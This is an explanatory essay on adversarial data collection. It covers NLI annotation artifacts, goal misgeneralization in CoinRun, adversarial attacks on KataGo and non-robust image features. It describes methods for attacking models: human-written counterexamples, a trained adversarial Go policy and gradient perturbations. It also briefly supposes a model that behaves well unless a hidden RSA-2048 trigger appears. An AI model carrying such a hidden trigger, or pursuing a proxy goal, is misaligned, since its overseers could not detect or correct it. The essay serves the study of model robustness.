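# Human adversaries and the spurious cues that people cannot perceive

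## How people look for a model's shortcuts by writing counterexamples

In adversarial data collection, people write inputs meant to make a particular machine-learning model fail. The writer, called a human adversary, succeeds when the model gets an input wrong and other people get it right. Researchers use the collected inputs to test the model or train its successor, usually over several rounds. The method grew out of a concern that models can score well on standard tests by picking up patterns in the data that have little to do with the task. People are good at finding some of these patterns, but it is less clear whether they can find the rest. This matters to anyone who treats a model's ability to withstand human adversaries as evidence of what it has learned.

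### Cues, shortcuts and artifacts

Much of the early work used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a first sentence entails a second one, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), a large collection of such pairs. The first sentence is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The second, which contradicts the first, is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

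A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the answer. One cue here lies in the meaning: people who sell things normally take money for them. Another is the mere presence of the word "not". Negation words turn up much more often in SNLI's contradictions than in its other pairs, so a model can guess "contradiction" from the word alone and ignore the first sentence. That makes the presence of "not" a spurious cue, one that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no part in making it right, so the link can break elsewhere. (What the "not" denies does matter, of course. That it occurs at all does not.)

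A shortcut is a rule a model has learned that relies on a spurious cue, such as "if the second sentence has a negation word, answer contradiction". A counterexample is an input for which the shortcut gives a different answer from the intended one. One example is the second sentence "The woman is not alone", which contains "not" but follows from the first sentence.

SNLI's negation cue came from the people who wrote its sentences. Crowd workers were given an image caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true of the image, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They worked fast and fell into habits. For the false sentence, they often negated something or wrote that everyone was sleeping. For the true one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or left out a number. For the one that might be true, they added a purpose, such as saying that a woman selling bamboo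 was working "to help provide for her family". An annotation artifact is a spurious cue like this, which enters a dataset through the habits of the people who wrote or labelled it. Some of the habits may have come from the instructions, which included an example where two running dogs were described as "animals outdoors".

### Two early demonstrations

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits give away. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs, on the second sentences alone. It named the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and for 52 to 54% of those in MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied text. Always guessing the commonest label would have scored about 34 or 35%. To see which words did the work, they compared how often each word and label occur together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

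PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Words such as "nobody" and "no" were strongly associated with contradiction. But no single word was very frequent, so the classifier succeeded by combining many small writing habits. Length was another of these, as neutral sentences tended to be long and entailed ones short.

They then divided the test pairs into those the second-sentence classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the full models relied on the same cues, but hard pairs may be hard for other reasons as well. Deleting the pairs that contain a cue would not necessarily solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in the other two classes,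 so it becomes a new cue against contradiction.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, isolated a single suspicion more cleanly. They suspected that models assume a sentence entails any other sentence made out of its words. In MultiNLI's training data they counted 2,158 pairs that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. So they built a test called HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of which break the rule or a narrower version of it. "The doctors visited the lawyer", for instance, does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". (For the bamboo seller, "Two men selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock" would do the same job.)

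Four models with high scores on MultiNLI mostly got under 10% of the rule-breaking pairs right, where chance is 50%. BERT, a pretrained language model then among the strongest, scored 0% when the templates simply swapped subject and object. Crowd workers got only 76% of the test right, but they erred about equally on both kinds of pair, which someone following the rule would not do. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the failures went away. One model, which ignores word order by design, still did poorly on the pairs that depend on word order. The other three were already capable of handling such pairs, but the original training data had rarely required it.

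Both results describe an older kind of model, a small one that learned the task from one or two corpora. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that the best large models of their time scored 80 to 90% on some of the older NLI tests. They also examined 40 of the MultiNLI answers that the largest model got "wrong", and every one involved some ambiguity over the label. The older kind of model still fails when it is trained in the usual way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong label.

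Artifacts also appear when language models replace crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to three language models. A classifier that read only the second sentence of each pair got 86 to 96% right on the machine-written pairs, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 alone wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

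HANS worked because McCoy and colleagues had a particular shortcut in mind before they wrote any templates. This kind of test can confirm or rule out a shortcut only after someone has thought of it.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, let the writers choose what to target in the model. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of them a passage (the context) and a target label. One passage in the third round was a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment, so the worker had to write a sentence that follows from the passage but that the model would label some other way.

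After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model gave to each label, so even a failed attempt showed whether a change of wording had pushed the model towards a mistake. The worker continued until the model made a mistake or the worker reached the limit, which was 5 attempts in the first round and 10 in later rounds.

The worker in the goose example wrote that the crowd believed they knew the animal's name, and the model answered "neutral". The worker had to explain the model's error, and suggested that the word "believed" may have made the sentence look ambiguous. Two other people then judged the pair as verifiers, and both agreed that the sentence follows. When two verifiers disagreed, a third broke the tie. The researchers discarded an example if the writer and the verifiers still disagreed. Workers earned a bonus for model errors that verifiers confirmed.

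At the end of the round, the researchers trained a new model on that round's examples and the older data. The training set included attempts that had not fooled the previous model, while the test set contained only verified errors. The workers then attacked the new model.

| Round | Model under attack | Source of the passages | Limit on tries | Mean tries per verified error | Verified error rate |
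|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 5 | 3.4 | 18.33% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, one picked at random each turn | Wikipedia | 10 | 6.4 | 8.07% |
| 3 | As in round 2, with round 2's examples added to training | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to guides and others | 10 | 6.4 | 8.60% |

The last column gives the share of all written examples that the model got wrong and the verifiers confirmed. This share more than halved after the first round, although writers now had twice as many tries. It rose slightly in round 3, when new kinds of text were added, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.92%. The adversarial examples account for only part of the improvement, because RoBERTa was a stronger model than BERT to begin with and had extra training data of other kinds. A fairer comparison keeps the model type fixed. The BERT model that writers attacked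 in round 1 scored zero on that round's test set by construction. The same kind of model scored 44.2% after training on the first round's examples, and 57.3% after training on the second round's as well.

So the workers found real weaknesses, and training on what they found helped, but weaknesses remained. Madaan and colleagues reported that no model they tried in 2024 scored above 70% on the third round. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models of modest size on the same round, and the models' best macro-F1 scores ranged from about 50 to 67. Macro-F1 averages a model's accuracy over the three labels and takes false alarms into account.

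It is much less clear which cues the workers had found. The reason a worker gives for the model's error is a guess, and no step of the procedure checks it. In the goose example, the model may have responded to the word "believed" or to the sentence's length. Nie and colleagues tagged 500 examples from each round by the kind of inference they require. Numbers, often dates and ages, were involved in 38% of the first round's tagged examples and 32% of the second's, and more than half of the tagged examples in every round required outside facts. But these tags describe the reasoning a reader has to do, and a model may have been responding to something else in the text.

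Some artifacts remained. A model trained on only the second sentences from all the NLI data still scored 42.8% on the third round's test set, where chance is 33%. Nie and colleagues attribute such above-chance accuracy to habits of phrasing that nobody had removed by hand, such as extra negation in contradictions.

### From wrong answers to wrong goals

A system that acts can likewise learn a proxy goal, which agrees with the intended goal in training but departs from it in some other situation. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent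 generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level, because it had learned to go where the coin usually was.

The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply going right. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. Each candidate proxy needed its own counterexample, and someone had to think of the proxy before building the level to test it.

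Raw success rates can hide a proxy like this one, because an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% a baseline agent managed.

Once the experimenters knew what to vary, the repair required only small changes to training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and reported that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

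Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation should be treated separately from one that simply acts incompetently there. A better model of the world will tend to help with incompetence, but it can make pursuit of the wrong goal worse, because the system then plans more effectively towards that goal.

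### The argument

Anyone who watches a few levels of CoinRun can see that the coin is always on the right, so the obvious test is to move it. Nie and colleagues hoped that having people attack models would deal with dataset biases in general. They wrote that "if such biases exist, they will allow humans to fool the models", and the resulting examples can then be used to train the biases away. The argument for doubting this approach has four steps.

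1. People can aim only at cues they notice or imagine. A writer who has never suspected sentence length will not set out to vary it.
2. Models also use cues that people neither notice nor imagine. In images, for example, some useful cues can be reversed by changes to the pixels too slight for a person to see.
3. Those cues stay predictive in the data people write, including the examples they write as adversaries, because nobody is trying to break the link. (An attack on one cue might still break another by accident, and how often that happens is a matter for experiment.)
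4. So a model can survive every attack people make on it and still depend on such a cue. Its survival does not rule out a shortcut, or in a system that acts a proxy goal, built on something its attackers never thought to change.

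## What an adversary must be able to do to break a cue

The argument starts from the claim that people can aim only at cues they notice or imagine. That makes noticing sound like the whole job, but someone who sets out to break a cue has to do four things:

- detect the cue, meaning tell whether a given input has it
- suspect that the model uses it
- vary it, meaning produce an input in which the cue and the right answer come apart
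- judge the right answer to that input in a way that other people accept

All four are easy for SNLI's negation cue. Anyone can see the word "not", and anyone who reads enough of the contradictions will start to wonder about it. Writing "The woman is not alone" takes seconds, and few people will dispute that it follows from a premise that says she is talking to two men. An adversary can break a cue if and only if they can do all four things, and what helps with one failure may not help with another.

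Take detection. Suppose every cat photo in a training set carried a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels one brightness step out of 256 lighter than they would otherwise be. A model could learn to answer "cat" from the checkerboard alone. A person looking at the photos would see only cats, and would go on seeing only cats after hearing about the pattern. (They could write a program to find it, but then the program would be doing the detecting.)

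A hint does not help an adversary who cannot perceive the cue, but it can be enough for one who simply has not suspected that it exists, as happened in the board game Go.

### A weakness in plain sight

In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by placing stones on every empty point next to it. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This program could query a fixed copy of KataGo on any position but had no access to its weights.

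The first attacker won by getting KataGo, playing without any lookahead, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic by hand and trained another attacker. The new attacker sets up a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It is otherwise a poor player, and the game records in *Human games* include two in which a novice on the research team beat it comfortably.

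Nobody knows exactly which cue KataGo uses to rate a group of stones as safe, but the rating goes wrong on large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) isolated the ring's effect by comparing two positions on a small board, both winning for Black. A Go program they had trained themselves gave White a 79.9% chance of winning in the position with a ring, but only 1.7% when they swapped one stone so that the ring no longer closed.

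People can easily see a ring of stones. Yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo or used it to analyse games since its release in 2019. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then studied the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 against the strongest bot available on a public Go server, with no computer help during play. The fifteenth game also ended in a captured ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

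Other people then beat other leading programs in the same way. *Beyond the Board* reports that online players identified further ring positions, which KataGo's developers added to its training. It seems much more likely that earlier players did not suspect the weakness than that they suspected it and failed to exploit it, because people copied the attack so readily once they knew of it.

### Knowing the weakness and failing to use it

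Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness, in a December 2023 version of KataGo already trained on ring positions. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attacking program won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches before playing. They estimate that this version is already superhuman at 64 visits.

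Pelrine understood the attack and found the shapes fairly easy to set up. The attack worked against KataGo at one visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is controlling how KataGo divides its search. KataGo has to examine the gift enough to rate it as a good move but not enough to reach the disaster that follows, and this depends on the moves available everywhere else on the board. The attacking program can probably control this balance much more precisely than a person can.

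Skill and persistence mattered in the other attacks. One new version of the ring attack took Pelrine more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while another, which uses a bigger ring, worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits. The first win relied on a final move with two purposes, which the attacking program does not seem to use. Tseng and colleagues think the program may be exploiting subtle blind spots in KataGo, or some part of its strategy that they missed. So a person can reproduce an attack's result without finding everything the attack depends on.

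In the extreme case, people can describe a cue completely and still be unable to vary it. For example, a model might behave well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A computer can quickly check a proposed pair of factors, but nobody has a practical way to find them.

### Answers that people dispute

An input counts as a counterexample only if people agree on the right answer. Over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the model's answer differed from the writer's label on 18.54% of the examples, but after verification Nie and colleagues could count only about half of these (9.52% of all examples) as errors. Some of the rest were presumably writers' mistakes, and others were open to dispute.

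One example that narrowly survived verification used a passage defining melee weapons as those used hand to hand, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat. One verifier called this a contradiction, another called it neutral, and the third sided with the first. Labels can be just as disputable in ordinary test sets. For one of the large-model "errors" that Madaan and colleagues examined, 31 out of 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

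A test needs correct answers, so it makes sense to discard disputed inputs, but doing so can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a model relies on the word "not" only when the meaning of the sentences leaves the answer unclear. Verifiers will tend to disagree about the same inputs where the shortcut affects the model's answer, so discarding those inputs also removes evidence of the shortcut.

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, treat this as a problem about what an adversary is really searching for. Let p(y) be the share of people who choose label y for some input, and q(y) the probability the model gives that label. The model's average loss, scored against the label of a randomly chosen person, splits into two parts:

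−Σ p(y) log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p), measures how much people disagree with each other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's, and is the only part of the loss that reflects the model's error. If people split evenly between two labels and the model gives each 50%, the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), all of it from human disagreement. The loss is lower, at 0.51, if everyone chooses "entailment" and the model gives it 60%, but all of that loss comes from the model's error.

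An adversary who looks for high loss may therefore collect ambiguous inputs that reveal nothing wrong with the model. Verification is meant to remove these, but it can also remove inputs where people split evenly and the model assigns 99% probability to one label. On those inputs, the model's share of the loss is 1.61, far more than in either of the other cases.

Li and Michael tested whether training on adversarial data has this kind of side effect. They trained one version of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on SNLI and MultiNLI, about 943,000 pairs that people wrote without trying to fool a model. They trained a second version only on Adversarial NLI, about 163,000 pairs, and a third on all three datasets. They then tested each version on 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs with 100 human labels each, enough to give a good estimate of p for every pair.

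Li and Michael found no clear difference in accuracy between the three models, whether or not people agreed on a pair. But the model trained only on adversarial data gave one answer almost all the probability on many more pairs, and its uncertainty rose less as people disagreed more. Its probabilities were also much further from people's, especially on the pairs they disagreed about most. When it gave an answer more than 80% probability, it overstated its chance of being right by more than the other models did, clearly on SNLI but only marginally on MultiNLI. Adding the ordinary data fixed the problem. Nie and colleagues had trained on both kinds of data, so Li and Michael saw no reason to worry about standard practice.

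The unchanged accuracy is not very reassuring, because on the most disputed pairs all three models were already close to chance and had little room to get worse. The cause of the overconfidence is also unclear. Li and Michael suspect the filtering for agreement, but they point out that writers may have preferred sure-fire mistakes to begin with. Adversarial NLI may also be a different kind of text from the test pairs, though in that case accuracy should probably have fallen too.

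Filtering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because about four fifths of the examples people wrote had not fooled the model and could enter the training set unchecked. The experiment suggests that adversarial examples alone teach a model little about where people disagree, but it does not identify a particular shortcut that survived for this reason.

### Breaking a cue by accident

An adversary can also break a cue without detecting or suspecting it. Someone still has to produce the input, and other people still have to agree on its answer, but a writer trying something else may manage this by luck. In the goose example, the worker may have broken a length cue while aiming at the word "believed". The probabilities on the worker's screen make such luck more likely, because a writer can keep a helpful change without knowing why it works.

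The attacking program discovered the ring attack through this kind of accident, on a very large scale. Nobody told it about rings. Training reinforced whatever won games, and finding the attack took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human players had years of ordinary games in which to stumble on the same attack, but large rings are rare in ordinary play, which gives players little reason to build them.

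Accidental breaks are also harder to repeat. Someone who unknowingly breaks a length cue doesn't know how to write 50 more examples of the same kind, as they would after deliberately breaking the negation cue.

Training a program against a known attack may fix only part of the weakness. KataGo's developers at first started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The updated program could defend against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, the newest they tested, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The new attacker also won by capturing rings, but they were bigger and more oblong. A person who can defend against one kind of ring has little trouble with the others, but KataGo's training did not carry over in the same way.

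### How far an adversary's reach extends

Whether an adversary can break a cue depends on who they are, how long they have and what tools they can use. Strong players did not find the ring attack on their own, but an expert could soon carry it out after studying some game records. A program could carry out the gift attack at 512 visits, but the same expert could not. Workers on Adversarial NLI spent about three to six minutes on average for each verified error. That is enough time to exploit cues that a writer can guess quickly, but it would leave little time to build a test like HANS.

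The first step of the argument therefore needs to specify the adversary's time and tools. Within those limits, an adversary can target only cues that they can detect, suspect, vary and judge, and can break others only by accident. This puts more cues out of reach than the original wording did, because people may see a cue clearly and still be unable to vary it or agree on the answer. It also makes the limit less permanent, since a hint or a better tool can bring a cue within reach without any change to the model.

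## Non-robust features in images

The checkerboard in the cat photos was hypothetical, but image classifiers do seem to use patterns that people cannot see. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. In images, the alteration (called a perturbation) is often too slight to notice, and nobody could find it by eye. A program finds it by working out how each pixel affects the model's answer, then changing each one slightly in the direction that does most to make the answer wrong.

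Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these failures come from patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images. Researchers had previously seen the failures mostly as flaws in the models. If the paper is right, these patterns are a good example of cues that people neither notice nor imagine.

### A thousand faint pixels

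Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled so that it averages 0 and has variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it tends to share the label's sign:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if a positive bound still holds after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

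E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, and the value of each is 0.05y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where y is the image's class, +1 or −1. The sign of a single pixel matches the class only 52% of the time. When a model adds up all 1,000 pixels, the signal grows to 50, but the noise's standard deviation grows only to √1000, or about 31.6. The sum therefore has the right sign about 94% of the time.

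Suppose an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.1, a tenth of the noise, against the label. Each pixel's average moves from 0.05y to −0.05y, the signal becomes −50, and accuracy drops to about 6%. After rescaling, the expected value of y · f(x) goes from 0.85 to −0.85, so the sum is useful but not robust.

A person might notice if all the pixels in one class of images were brighter. The arithmetic is the same if half the pixels are slightly brighter and the other half slightly darker, in a fixed, scattered pattern, but overall brightness then no longer distinguishes the class.

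The faint pixels improve a model's accuracy even when an obvious cue is available. If the images also contain one strong cue with an average of 2y and the same noise, that cue alone gives 97.7% accuracy, and 97.1% after a shift of 0.1. The best weighted combination of the strong cue and the faint pixels reaches 99.5%, so training that rewards only accuracy will favour the combination. The same shift cuts the combination's accuracy to about 69%.

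### Learning from photos with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photos contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose visible content was useless. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes such as dogs and ships, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a classifier on the original photos in the ordinary way.
2. For each training photo they picked one of the ten classes at random, for example "ship" for a photo of a dog.
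3. They perturbed the photo very slightly so that the classifier would answer "ship".
4. They changed the photo's label to "ship".
5. They trained a new classifier on the relabelled photos, then tested it on ordinary photos with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with its labels shuffled, and seems to offer nothing to learn. Yet the new classifier labeled 63.3% of the ordinary test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations connected the training photos to their labels, so Ilyas and colleagues infer that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photos of the target class.

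Ilyas and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which every photo of a given class received the same new label. This addresses the objection that perturbing a dog photo towards "ship" might add a weak trace of a visible ship feature, which the new classifier could learn from. If all dogs are relabelled "horse", for example, the visible features of dogs predict the training label perfectly, but a classifier that relies on them will call every ordinary dog a horse at test time. The new classifier still scored 43.7%, so it had learned something else even though an easy visible rule was available.

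Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar results. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version on five kinds of medical image. These included the tissue slides in the table and chest X-rays, where a classifier trained on relabelled images detected pneumonia with 81.6% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

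| Images | Study | Guessing | Trained on the original images | Random new labels | Fixed new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues | 10% | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Larger photos, nine classes | Ilyas and colleagues | about 11% | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Crawford and colleagues | 10% | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Tissue slides | Mouton and colleagues | 11% | 88.6% | 59.2% | not tested |

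Mouton and colleagues also estimated how much these features contribute to ordinary accuracy. They trained a second set of models to resist perturbations, which discourages reliance on non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 percentage points. But the resistant models usually did better on images altered by noise, blur, compression and similar changes, though not on the pneumonia X-rays. On altered tissue slides they scored 45.8%, compared with 24.9% for the ordinary models. Spurious cues would produce this general pattern, because they improve accuracy when new images resemble the training data and reduce it when they do not. However, the alterations were artificial and the images were only 32 pixels wide.

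A perturbation made to fool one model often fools others too, as we would expect if different models learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled photos, and the types that learned the most were also the ones that the original model's perturbations fooled most often.

Some adversarial examples do not involve a predictive pattern. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from different random starting points. New classifiers trained on relabelled sets of these images scored only 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones. Such adversarial examples, which the researchers call "adversarial bugs", seem to be quirks of a particular network. They are also fragile. After a random crop, rotation or change of colour, the network gave about 86% of them their original label again,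 but it still mislabelled 95% of ordinary adversarial examples.

A model that fails on an imperceptible change may not have been using a cue. When Crawford and colleagues allowed changes of up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks had little effect on the copies, compared with almost none at 8 levels.

### Features that matter to only one kind of training

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that a pattern can be useful for classification without containing much information about the image. The paper compares non-robust features to a meaningless mark that someone has planted in the training data, which a classifier can also learn to rely on.

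To test this, they made one set of images that kept only the features used by an ordinary classifier, and another that kept only those used by a perturbation-resistant one. They trained networks on each set in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and instead trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of what the same method achieves on normal images.

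The non-robust images worked fairly well for training with labels and much worse for the other methods. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods retained 31% of its normal accuracy, compared with 79% on the robust images. Perturbations made for a network trained one way rarely fooled networks trained another way. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to a particular training method.

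That conclusion barely weakens the argument about human adversaries, because a classifier can still depend on a cue that helps only with classification. The comparison may also be somewhat biased against non-robust features. Li and colleagues extracted them from a classifier trained with labels, and training without labels does little to make a network use a faint pattern when the rest of the image is much easier to detect. Networks trained without labels may use different invisible cues, which would explain why perturbations transfer so poorly between methods.

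### Storing more features than there is room for

Research on how networks store what they learn poses a more serious challenge. A layer can represent each feature as a direction in its activation space. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store many more features if only a few tend to be present at once. This is called superposition. The directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

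On ordinary images this interference has little effect on the network, but an adversary can make it add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, then increasing all of them by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Each change is small, and the combination looks like noise to a person.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the networks generally became more vulnerable. Training the networks to resist perturbations also reduced superposition. Nobody knows how to control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so there they could test only whether resistance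 reduces it. Indirect evidence suggested that it does, because a tool for splitting activations into separate features worked better on the resistant versions.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) predicted the direction of adversarial perturbations from the overlaps between features. In small networks, the perturbations that a standard attack found closely matched this prediction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had enough room to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

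Stevinson and colleagues also trained larger image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and forced the ten classes through a narrow layer. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes correlated at 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary. The low correlation with ten dimensions suggests that overlap between the final classes explains little when there are as many dimensions as classes, although interference in earlier layers may still matter.

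Superposition also suggests another reading of the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. For example, perturbing a dog photo towards "ship" might slightly activate the network's detectors for hulls and water. A new network with similarly arranged features could learn to connect those detectors with "ship", then recognise ordinary ships by their visible hulls. In that case, only the training photos would need to contain an invisible signal. None of these studies tested this reading directly.

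The reason resistant models lose accuracy is similarly uncertain. Mouton and colleagues attribute the loss to giving up non-robust features. But if resistance requires less superposition, as Gorton and Lewis suggest, resistant models also have room for fewer features of every kind, which could explain some of the loss.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that training for resistance makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition. Elimadi tested this in the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. The design follows the theoretical model in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024), where non-robust features outnumber robust ones. Training for resistance made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at all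 four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

The result is neat but not very surprising, because the attack could easily overwhelm a faint feature. Such a feature could have a value of at most 0.2, and the allowed perturbation was several times that size. The toy network also reproduces its input instead of classifying it, so "non-robust" here means faint, with no label for the feature to predict. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but not how much of a real classifier's vulnerability each explains.

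There is little doubt that images can contain cues people cannot perceive. The thousand-pixel example shows how such cues could work, and the relabelling results are what one would expect if real photos contained them. It is less certain how much of a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photos depends on them.

### Invisible parts of visible things

A non-robust feature could be an accident of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise, or a tiny part of something visible, such as the fine detail of a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) describe features of the second kind as "entangled" with robust ones and present an experiment designed to detect them.

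In one experiment, classifiers were trained on photos relabelled so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested on images constructed so that only robust features were useful. If the two sets of features were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored 21 to 23%. With fixed new labels, which make visible features count against the classifier, they scored 11 to 14%. On a nine-class set of larger photos, where chance is about 11%, the corresponding ranges were 24 to 31% and 22 to 24%.

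So at least some non-robust features are entangled with visible ones. The evidence is thin for CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, although that version's scores should understate the entanglement. The classifiers were also weaker than those of Ilyas and colleagues, scoring 46.8% and 21.9% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos.

Entanglement makes it hard to remove non-robust features by editing the data. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make training images that kept only robust features, and ordinary training on these images produced some resistance to attack. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and found that the resistance disappeared under stronger attacks. With changes of up to 8 brightness levels, a model trained specifically to resist attack was right 61.6% of the time, while one trained on the edited images was right 2.0% of the time. Most of the successful attacks on the second model still seemed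 to use non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features contain non-robust ones, which a network trained in the ordinary way can learn again.

Entanglement also makes it harder for a human adversary to break the link between an invisible cue and its label by accident. Suppose someone tries to fool a cat classifier by photographing a cat that is sitting in a bathtub or wearing a hat. The photo will still show real whiskers with the same fine detail, so the invisible cue will still indicate "cat". Breaking the link requires changing that detail while keeping the cat recognisable, which a photographer has no reason to try. However, the fine detail of a whisker is part of what a cat looks like, so it is less clearly spurious than a cue that exists only by accident in the dataset.

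### Perturbations that influence people

People are at least slightly sensitive to these patterns. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made perturbations that fooled many networks at once, then showed the perturbed images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The perturbations were large enough to see, but people with unlimited time would generally still name the right object.

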